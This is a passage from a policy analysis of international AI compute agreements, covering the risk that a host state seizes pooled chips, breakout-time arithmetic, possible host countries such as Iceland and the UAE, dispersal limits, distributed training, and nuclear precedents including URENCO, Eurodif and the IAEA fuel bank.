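Better algorithms help the host because they reduce F. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of improvement of about a factor of three a year. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 240. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start of an agreement would then need about 4 × 10^23, which is below the draft's legal limit, and 100,000 H100s could train it in little more than an hour. This assumes progress continues at the historical rate, which the draft tries to prevent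 by restricting research. Under Plan A, everyone would instead publish their research, so a host that broke out would have the best algorithms in the world.

Some of those algorithms would be hard to assess before a seizure. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's hypothetical example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If an agreement bans large runs, researchers can't test which ideas behave this way. The host would have to test them after the seizure, which would take time, but it might find several large gains that no other government had expected.

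### Hosts that already have a strong model

Few hosts would have to train a model from scratch. A host that has no models of its own, and finds none at the seized site, can still download one with published weights. In October 2026 the best such models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An existing model is like Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium, in that most of the work needed to make the forbidden product is already done.

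The host can then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes data from Kaplan that suggest how much this can add. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better initial training. The scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little. For a host that starts with a good model, F includes only the additional training, which may be far less than the original run.

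If the existing model is dangerous enough, the host doesn't need to train a new one. It can load the weights in hours and put thousands of copies to work on cyberattacks or weapons research. The chips determine how many copies it can run and how fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall probably reflects cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a host with a fixed set of seized chips. The rest comes from more efficient models, so the same site could do more work each year.

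The host could also set its models to do AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can automate AI research and development, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. Companies have begun to automate this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, but that a gap remains between current systems and one that could design its successor on its own.

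*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One reason for the gap is that researchers also need compute for experiments. A seizure would relieve the shortage of compute, so a host with good models and a large captured site might get a bigger speed-up than the companies have. The estimate also covers only the models of its time, and better models would increase the speed-up.

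Other governments would struggle to check any of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government trying to estimate a rival's breakout time would have even less evidence.

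### The time left for other states

A short breakout time is dangerous only if other states need longer to respond. With Iran, they first had to detect a breakout. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that one year was enough to detect and prevent one, mainly because the United States had accepted that figure. JINSA thought a breakout time below two months could make it difficult for the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

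An open seizure is obvious, but it can still leave very little time to decide and act. A host with its own operators and laboratories might need one or two weeks to get the cluster working and another two to five weeks to train a 10^26 FLOP model on 100,000 H100s. That total of three to seven weeks is less than the two months that worried JINSA. If the seized site is already running a dangerous enough model, the host could use it within days. A host that has to recruit foreign experts or needs a 10^27 FLOP run would probably take most of a year.

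How long a host would need to build superintelligence is harder to estimate. A host that relied on automated research might need years, which would give sanctions time to work, or only a few months. Other states could not tell which from the number of chips, and they would have to choose a response while estimates still differed.

They also have to act before training ends. If they disable the cluster halfway through a run, the host has an unfinished model and few chips to finish it with. Once the run is complete, the host can copy the weights onto a few disks and hide them, so destroying the data centre will no longer remove the model. The host would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than it took to train.

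## Placing pooled compute in neutral or small states

A host that had to recruit foreign experts would take far longer to use seized chips than one with its own operators and AI laboratories. Parties to an agreement could therefore place pooled facilities in small or neutral states. Such a state could also take the chips away from a party that left the agreement. The main objection is that small states often cannot resist pressure from large ones.

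### Why a small host looks safer

After a seizure, a small state with few AI engineers would have to hire researchers from abroad. Other states could use visa bans, sanctions and better job offers to keep those researchers away, and would probably have months to do it.

Small states also depend heavily on trade, so sanctions that the United States or China could endure for years might hurt them within weeks, especially if they import their food, fuel and spare parts. And a state with no leading AI company has little to gain from joining a race to superintelligence. Hosting would bring it rent, electricity revenue and some diplomatic standing, all of which it would lose by seizing the site. Governments have accepted a custodian outside the great powers before. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

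The argument from talent is incomplete, because the host doesn't have to use the chips itself. It could invite in engineers from a stronger state, and the breakout would then take about as long as it would for that state. It could also sell remote access to the cluster. If the site held capable models, the host could copy and sell their weights.

### Weak hosts and strong patrons

A small state cannot defend a data centre against a major power. Norway and Iceland were both neutral when the Second World War began. Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, and Britain occupied Iceland a month later because it feared that Germany would take the island first. A government that suspected a rival of planning to seize a pooled facility would have the same motive to seize it first.

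A patron can also get what it wants in secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had it weaken the machines so that they could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the firm. A pooled AI facility would be a much more valuable target, and a host that relied on a patron for its defence would find it hard to refuse a request for secret access.

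A host may not stay neutral for as long as the agreement lasts. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries, yet it and Finland applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Switzerland stayed out of NATO but adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia, which then rejected it as a mediator, saying it was no longer neutral. A neutral host is useful only while both sides regard it as neutral, and it can't fully control how they see it.

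### Confiscation as a penalty for withdrawal

An agreement normally has to prevent the host from seizing the compute, but Scher and colleagues briefly mention an arrangement in which seizure by the host would be the remedy.

Article XV of the draft allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

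A government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to do this. The other parties could then resort to the "protective actions" in Article XII, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Strikes on a nuclear power's territory would be extremely dangerous, so the notes to Article XV suggest ways to make withdrawal harder. One is to put key AI infrastructure in third countries, where it "could be confiscated or destroyed if a party withdrew from the agreement". Scher and colleagues left this idea out of the draft itself because they chose to keep to minimal methods of deterrence.

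They don't describe how it would work, but the mechanism is simple. An American company, for example, would own chips in the third country and use them over a network. If the United States withdrew, the host would cut the site's power and network connection, then keep the chips or give them to the remaining parties. The host would need no researchers or administrative passwords, since it would only be trying to stop the cluster, which a few technicians could do in an hour. A state with no AI talent could therefore confiscate chips, even though it would struggle to use them.

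However, the penalty is serious only if the withdrawing state cannot manage without the confiscated chips. More than 10 million H100-equivalents would have to leave the United States before it had as little compute at home as China has now. Epoch AI's January 2026 count implies that a gigawatt (GW) supports about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the exported chips would need about 7 GW, roughly Switzerland's average electricity use. The agreement could spare existing data centres by sending only newly made chips abroad, but the balance would then shift slowly if the agreement also cut chip production.

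It is also unclear who would trust the host. The owner has to believe the host will leave the chips alone as long as the owner complies. The other parties have to believe the host will confiscate them promptly if the owner withdraws, even if the owner is a superpower threatening it with sanctions or invasion. Washington would trust a close ally not to confiscate American chips without cause, but for the same reason Beijing would doubt that the ally would ever confiscate them. A state close to China would have the opposite problem.

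Someone must also have the authority to order the confiscation. Under the draft, the Executive Council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If confiscation also needed consensus, the withdrawing power could block the order if it still had its seat. If the host could decide alone, one power might bribe or frighten it into seizing a rival's compute on a false accusation.

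An automatic rule would probably work better. If a party gave formal notice of withdrawal or expelled inspectors, the host would have to switch off that party's chips at once and keep them off until the remaining parties decided what to do. A nervous government would be more willing to switch off a cluster than to destroy it, because it could switch the cluster back on. The host would also need the right to stop owners from shipping their chips home shortly before withdrawing.

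### Selection criteria and four possible hosts

A host needs enough electricity, and a cool climate reduces the cost of cooling. Distance from rival powers makes an invasion or a strike harder. Alliances can protect the site, but they also give the host a powerful backer. The host's legal record shows whether its government keeps commitments to foreigners when they conflict with its own interests. The host should have little AI capacity of its own, because more capacity would let it use seized compute sooner.

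Commercial data centre developers care most about how soon they can get power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt (MW) American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Delay would hurt an arms-control agreement because the chips would have to sit in storage or stay with the powers that already held them while the host was building.

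Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) highest, largely because major projects move fastest there. They rank Germany last. Most European hosts would have to start almost from nothing. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

| Criterion | Switzerland | Iceland | Singapore | UAE |
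|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | About 7 GW average use; winter imports | Just over 2 GW, mostly for aluminium smelters | Mostly imported gas; little room to grow | Large, with fast construction |
| Climate | Mild | Cold | Hot and humid | Very hot |
| Distance from rivals | Inland, among friendly states | Remote Atlantic island | On a major shipping route | Within range of Iranian missiles |
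| Alliances | None | NATO member without an army | No formal alliance; close US military ties | Hosts US troops |
| Legal record | Long-standing host of international bodies; Crypto AG | Independent courts; 2008 bank crisis | Strong commercial courts; US concern over chip diversion | Little separation between rulers and the main AI firm |
| Domestic AI capacity | High | Very low | Moderate | Moderate and growing |

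Switzerland has the best claim to neutrality. It joined the sanctions on Russia but refused German requests to pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. However, it also has some of Europe's best AI researchers and a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on which Swiss universities have trained their own language model. If it seized a pooled facility, it would have a better chance than most small states of being able to use it.

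Iceland, with fewer than half a million people, comes closest to being a host that couldn't exploit the chips. Nearly all its electricity is renewable, but a large pool would compete with the country's smelters for power. Its record in a crisis is mixed. In the financial crisis of 2008, the government took control of the three largest banks within days and protected deposits at home, while British and Dutch customers of an Icelandic online bank had to turn to their own governments. A European court later ruled that Iceland had broken no rule, which would not reassure foreign owners of chips. Norway has far more hydropower but borders Russia. Both countries are in NATO, so China would probably not accept either as the sole custodian of Chinese chips.

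Singapore, unlike most other candidates, has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but its electricity supply is limited. The government paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, partly because they used so much power. Singapore might suit a store of idle chips or a small monitored site, but it could not host a large share of the world's running clusters.

The UAE can supply the power, but it is the least neutral of the four, and laboratories in Abu Dhabi already train their own models. None of the four would suit both superpowers as the host of a very large pool. Iceland would be a reasonable choice for a small one if China could accept a NATO member as host.

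### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These projects are commercial and not part of an arms-control treaty, but they are the best available example of small or middle-sized states hosting a great power's chips.

The Emirati project was to be a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1 GW data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At Epoch AI's ratio, 5 GW would support about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the number now outside the United States and China. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

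Most of the UAE campus doesn't exist yet. The UAE had 476 MW of working data centre capacity of all kinds in 2026, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). In late October, the campus's first 200 MW were still due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

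Even 200 MW could support about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If they worked as a single cluster, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days at best, or 11 days at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.

Control of the chips is divided. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The person who would advise the government on a seizure therefore already controls the main local partner. But most of the chips would reportedly go to American companies, and the US government decides whether to license the next shipment for export.

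The export licences have given Washington influence over the UAE. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for access to American chips. In July 2026 the United States allowed the UAE to buy advanced chips in bulk, after the UAE had helped the American campaign in the war with Iran, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. A host that depends this much on its supplier is unlikely to seize the supplier's chips, but the same dependence would give China no reason to trust it as a neutral custodian.

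The war also led Emirati officials to reconsider building one giant campus, after Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters said the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defences. Construction of the first 1 GW, near an air base that hosts American troops, should continue with some added protection. G42 says work is going as planned. Splitting the campus would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but the same government would still have physical control of every site.

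Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, says the war has not delayed its plans for more than 6 GW of data center capacity, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

### What foreign hosting costs the owner

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines these deals from the American side. It is the first paper in a series, with funding from Google.org. It describes the risks of building abroad but does not yet estimate how likely they are.

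A data centre abroad operates under local law, which may let the host government make a company disclose data or change how it runs the site. Even close allies' rules can conflict with American interests. A host could therefore interfere a great deal with a pooled facility without formally seizing it. A court order or a new data law might be enough, and the other parties would then have to argue about whether the host had broken the agreement.

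Brookings also warns of long-term dependency. Data centres are expensive and slow to move, so a host with a significant share of American AI infrastructure could use it as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The paper cautiously compares this dependency to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and notes that the United States might have to make new commitments to defend the sites.

The confiscation scheme relies on this leverage, but an agreement cannot easily limit its use to withdrawals. A host that can switch off a superpower's chips when that superpower withdraws can also threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or arms sales.

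According to Brookings, the size of these risks depends on who operates the facility, what work it does and how closely the host's strategy matches American aims. Strategic alignment is a sensible test for a US company choosing a site, but close alignment with Washington would be a disadvantage for a custodian that China also has to trust.

Inference for the public works better near its users because distance adds delay, but training can take place almost anywhere. An agreement could therefore keep public inference near its users and place hardware that is idle or used for training in a remote host state.

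### The American turn against foreign siting

The US government moved further from any such arrangement on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences.

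The rule is also meant to stop companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced models in other countries' data centres. Chinese companies have been renting capacity in places that can legally import the chips, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). The rule weakens one of Singapore's main qualifications as a custodian. A custodian has to keep track of every chip, and the US government now officially doubts that chips sent to Singapore will stay there.

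Four days later Trump said the United States would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, arguing that China would otherwise "take all of them". He also said his administration would not let a planned data centre in Finland go ahead, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He said he had not yet told his own officials, and he did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start.

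Trump's announcement is weaker evidence of policy than the Commerce Department's rule, which has a legal text and a deadline. But it has created uncertainty for planned Gulf data centre projects worth $153 billion, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). Washington had cleared bulk chip sales to the UAE only four months earlier. A small state that invested heavily in becoming a custodian could lose its supply of chips if the White House changed its mind.

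The Finnish case is particularly discouraging. Finland is a NATO ally, and it would rank above the United States in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model if American projects were delayed by a year. If the administration objects to an ordinary commercial data centre there, it is very unlikely to send 10 million H100-equivalents to a state that has orders to confiscate them. An administration that feared superintelligence more might accept the idea, but it would have to reverse current policy.

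Pooling compute in a third state is more plausible for the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China. They would need about 2 GW, which one large campus or a few smaller ones could supply. American companies operate many of these chips, however, so the US government would still have some influence over them. Such a pool could simplify inspections and make a breakout harder for the states that gave up their chips, but it would not affect the chips in the United States and China.

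## Spreading pooled compute across several host states

If a pool is too large for one small host, the parties could divide it among several. A government that seized the site on its territory would then get only part of the compute. How well this works depends on how small each host's share is and whether the hosts could combine their shares.

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The idea dates back to at least 1946, when a committee set up by the US State Department proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Its proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, recommended spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a "strategic balance" and to protect against "sudden seizure" by any one nation. The committee did not think armed guards could hold a plant against the country around it. It expected the real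 protection to come from other nations having similar plants on their own soil, so that a seizure need not put them at a disadvantage.

The committee also estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would give the other nations an unmistakable warning, and they could use that time to prepare. The United States took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and no one tested the idea.

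A host that seizes AI chips may need only weeks to build a dangerous system, whereas one that seizes nuclear plants would need a year to build a bomb. Dividing capacity equally among hosts also helps less with AI. If one state seized its nuclear plants, the others could seize theirs and deter it with bombs of their own. Responding the same way to a seizure of AI chips would leave several governments racing to build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. Each host's share therefore has to be small in absolute terms as well as equal to the others.

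### The largest safe share

A reasonable rule is that no host's share should allow a forbidden training run within the response window. The formula for training time, turned round, gives the largest share that meets this rule:

N = F / (W × p × u)

N is the number of chips a host may hold, and W is the response window in seconds. As before, F is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, and p × u is the speed each chip achieves in practice, which for an H100 is realistically at most about 10^15 FLOP per second.

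Suppose the forbidden run is 10^26 FLOP and other states need six months (about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds) to respond. Each host could then hold at most about 6,300 H100-equivalents, so a pool of a million chips would need about 158 hosts. If other states could respond in 30 days, each host's limit would rise to about 39,000 chips, and the pool would need only 26 hosts.

| Forbidden run | Safe share, 30-day response | Hosts per million chips | Safe share, six-month response | Hosts per million chips |
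|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 260 | 630 | 1,577 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 26 | 6,300 | 158 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 390,000 | 3 | 63,000 | 16 |

These figures are this reference's arithmetic, not published estimates, and they assume that the host starts training at once and does it well. At the lower speed Meta reached with Llama 3, the six-month share for a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 19,000 chips. At the original speed, if the host needed three of the six months to get the cluster working, the share would double to about 12,700 chips. But a host can prepare in secret, so the parties would be unwise to rely on a slow start.

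Other corrections make the safe share smaller. It has to cover all the AI chips a host can reach, including commercial and hidden ones. If better algorithms kept cutting F threefold each year, a share of 6,300 chips would fall to about 700 after two years and about 26 after five. The rule does not protect against a host that already has a dangerous model.

Current stocks are far too large for this rule. Stanford's count of 17.1 million H100-equivalents already looks low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 12 million H100-equivalents make up 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. With a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, spreading 44 million H100-equivalents would require about 6,900 hosts if the response takes six months, or 1,140 if it takes 30 days. If all 193 UN member states each hosted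 the most the rule allows for a six-month response, they would hold 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the total.

The United States has at least 12 million H100-equivalents, about 1,900 times the six-month share, and the stock is still growing. Dispersal alone therefore cannot make today's stock safe. It could work for a small pool, or after the parties had destroyed most of their chips. For a larger pool, they would need other measures to slow down a state that seizes chips.

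### The cost of having more hosts

Each additional host is another government that might seize the site it hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2% chance of seizing its site in any year and that the hosts decide independently. The chance of at least one seizure in a year is then 1 − 0.98^n, where n is the number of hosts. With ten hosts, it is about 18%.

| Hosts sharing a million chips | Chips per host | Best-case time for 10^26 FLOP | Chance of at least one seizure in a year |
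|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 2% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 12 days | 18% |
| 26 | 38,500 | 30 days | 41% |
| 158 | 6,300 | 6 months | 96% |

Under these assumptions, the average number of chips seized per year is 20,000 in every row. Spreading the chips across more hosts makes seizures more frequent but smaller, which is worthwhile only if each host's share is too small to be dangerous. Ten hosts with 100,000 chips each might be worse than one host with all of them, because a seizure would be about nine times as likely and any of the ten could still finish the run in under two weeks.

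In practice, the hosts' decisions would not be independent. A war or the collapse of the agreement could push many governments to act at once, and one seizure might frighten others into following. If the risk per host stayed at 2%, years with at least one seizure would be rarer than the table shows, but simultaneous seizures would be more common. Even small seizures would do political damage, and the agreement might not survive one every few years.

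More hosts also mean more sites to inspect. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties from spreading chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the inspectorate they propose could order a party to consolidate further. They also suggest that inspectors be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Monitoring a few hundred sites would have a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, but each AI site would need its own permanent team of inspectors.

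### Combining seized sites

The safe share also assumes that each host acts alone. Several hosts could seize their sites together and train one model across all of them. How much they would gain depends mainly on the links between the sites.

Training normally requires links between chips with delays of a few millionths of a second and speeds of hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Sites in different countries can't achieve such short delays, since a signal takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre.

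However, distant sites can work together if they split the data and have enough network capacity to exchange the results. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a huge training run across 23 American sites on 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. It estimates that the distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and that the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Hosts planning a seizure would struggle to build such a network unnoticed. An agreement could also ban dedicated links between pooled facilities in different host states.

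Without dedicated fibre, the sites have to communicate less. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that lets the sites work at different speeds. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, and slow sites catch up later. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, though the experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. *SPICE* (November 2026) reported better results over slow links when each site sent smaller updates to more of the others.

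Training a model across several sites wastes some compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. It also found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, mostly because the volunteer networks had few chips. Hosts with pooled facilities would have many more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, MIRI, 2026) estimates that slow links make training about three times as expensive but don't prevent it, although the estimate extrapolates well beyond existing experiments.

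Even with losses of this size, hosts could defeat the dispersal rule by combining their chips. If eight hosts pooled 6,300 chips each and lost a third of the compute, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 34 days, compared with six months for one host alone. If they lost two thirds, they would need about 68 days. For any group of eight to need six months at the smaller loss, each host could hold only about 1,200 chips, and a million chips would have to be spread across some 840 hosts.

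MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a covert version of the problem, in which a developer trains a model on many small, undeclared groups of chips. MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its draft's definition of a cluster that states must register. It expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to expose most such operations. These measures are meant to detect secret training, so they would not stop a group of hosts that acted openly.

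After an open seizure, though, other states would know where the sites were and could try to cut the cables between them. They would have to cut nearly every cable, since the newer methods can work over modest connections. Some work also needs hardly any communication between sites. Each host could run its own copies of an existing model, and reinforcement learning suffers less from slow links because most of its chips are generating practice attempts.

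For these reasons, an agreement should count close allies as one host. This leaves far fewer useful hosts. If the world had five blocs that would never cooperate in a seizure, the 30-day rule would allow a total pool of about 193,000 chips, less than 2% of what the United States has now.

### Giving each state a different part

The parties could instead give each state something the others need. One state might hold the chips, another the model weights, and a third the software and staff that keep the cluster running. A state that seized what it hosted would then have only one part of a working system, and the agreement would need only a few hosts.

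Spreading pooled compute across several host states helps only if the seizing state cannot replace the missing parts within the response window. Withholding new chips, for example, would not stop a month-long training run, because the seized cluster already has its chips.

Withholding the model from the host would also give only limited protection. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for several participants to train and use a model together while none of them holds the complete weights. A host that seized its own part could not run the model alone. This might protect a dangerous model that the parties wanted to share, but public demonstrations of related methods have only reached small models of about 8 billion parameters. The bigger problem is that AI chips can run almost any model, so the host could use the seized chips to run its own model or one with published weights.

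Withholding operators would barely affect the United States or China, which have their own. Against either country, the withheld part would have to be an essential piece of hardware or a permission the chips need to run, such as a cryptographic key shared among several states.

Splitting functions also gives every participant the power to halt lawful work. If each of ten states had a 2% yearly chance of withholding its part, the system would stop in about 18% of years. A stopped cluster is much less dangerous than a seized one, but states would be reluctant to depend on a system that any participant could stop for hospitals or public services.

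### URENCO

Uranium enrichment is a useful precedent because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop them jointly in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Their company, Urenco, now has plants in all three countries and in the United States. Britain owns a third of it, and the Netherlands and two German utilities own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments considers changes of ownership and transfers of technology, according to Urenco.

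A separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), controls all the secret knowledge of how to design and manufacture URENCO's centrifuges (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). URENCO owns ETC jointly with the French nuclear company Orano, formerly Areva. ETC supplies the French and American plants with sealed machines, so their operators can run the centrifuges without learning how to build them. The partners had good reason to be careful, because in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

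Sealing the centrifuges prevents copying but not seizure. A government that took over a plant would still have thousands of working machines. Similarly, very few countries can make advanced AI chips, but many could use a cluster that someone else had installed. No URENCO host has ever seized its plant, but the hosts are close allies, so this is only weak evidence that the arrangement would restrain rivals.

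A British request in 2026 tested how far the partners could restrain one another. On 29 June, URENCO announced that Britain had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The Treaty of Almelo bars URENCO's plants from making such uranium for nuclear weapons but not for submarines, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

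The panel thinks the most practical option is a separate military plant, and finds that the treaties give the other partners no legal power to stop Britain from building one. The partners could still refuse to supply the centrifuges by voting against it in ETC. But the Dutch government told its parliament that URENCO was obliged to cooperate and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had not taken a public position. The panel expects the project to go ahead.

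The British case shows that a partner able to withhold something may choose not to withhold it from an ally, though it is not a breakout, because Britain already has nuclear weapons and made its request openly. An AI agreement that split functions among states would need to give the essential parts to rivals and state explicitly when those rivals must withhold them.

### Eurodif

Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in France. The other partners helped pay for the plant and would buy its fuel, but only France operated it and had access to the technology. This made it hard for the other partners to steal the technology or divert uranium, but it also left them dependent on France.

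Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which would have entitled it to 10% of the enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. The government then demanded its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders.

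The two sides settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver any, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never supplied Iran with nuclear fuel.

Iran nevertheless remained a part-owner. It held 40% of a joint company with France, and that company held 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was about 10%. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Its shares entitled it to dividends but gave it no control over the plant.

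Iran had cancelled the original deal itself, so France did not simply confiscate its share. But Iran has used the episode ever since to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home. Owners of AI chips in a foreign pool could draw the same conclusion if the host cut off their access, even for a defensible reason, and would then have a strong motive to build their own clusters outside the agreement.

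Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas URENCO rests on a treaty between governments. A state that sends its chips abroad would want at least a treaty, so that the host could not change the terms by passing a domestic law.

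## Host-country agreements and legal immunity from seizure

A treaty to protect AI chips kept abroad would probably be a host-country agreement, which sets out how a state will treat the property and staff of a foreign government or international body on its territory. These agreements usually grant inviolability, which bars host authorities from entering, searching or seizing certain premises or property. Embassies and the United Nations headquarters in New York have this protection. The nearest precedent for a pooled AI facility is a uranium warehouse in Kazakhstan.

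### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In December 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a bank of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel. A country whose supplier cut it off for political reasons could buy from the bank, so it would have less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make bomb material. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only state that had offered to host the bank (Yudin 2011, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). It signed an agreement with the IAEA in August 2015.

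The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of uranium in 60 cylinders, enough to fill the core of one large reactor, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Donors pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 on 10 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019).

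The IAEA owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan's Ulba Metallurgical Plant stores it. The plant owns and manages the warehouse and has the main responsibility for its safety and security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. Kazakh police guard the boundary. Only the IAEA can release the uranium, and only to a member state that cannot get fuel elsewhere and meets the agency's conditions.

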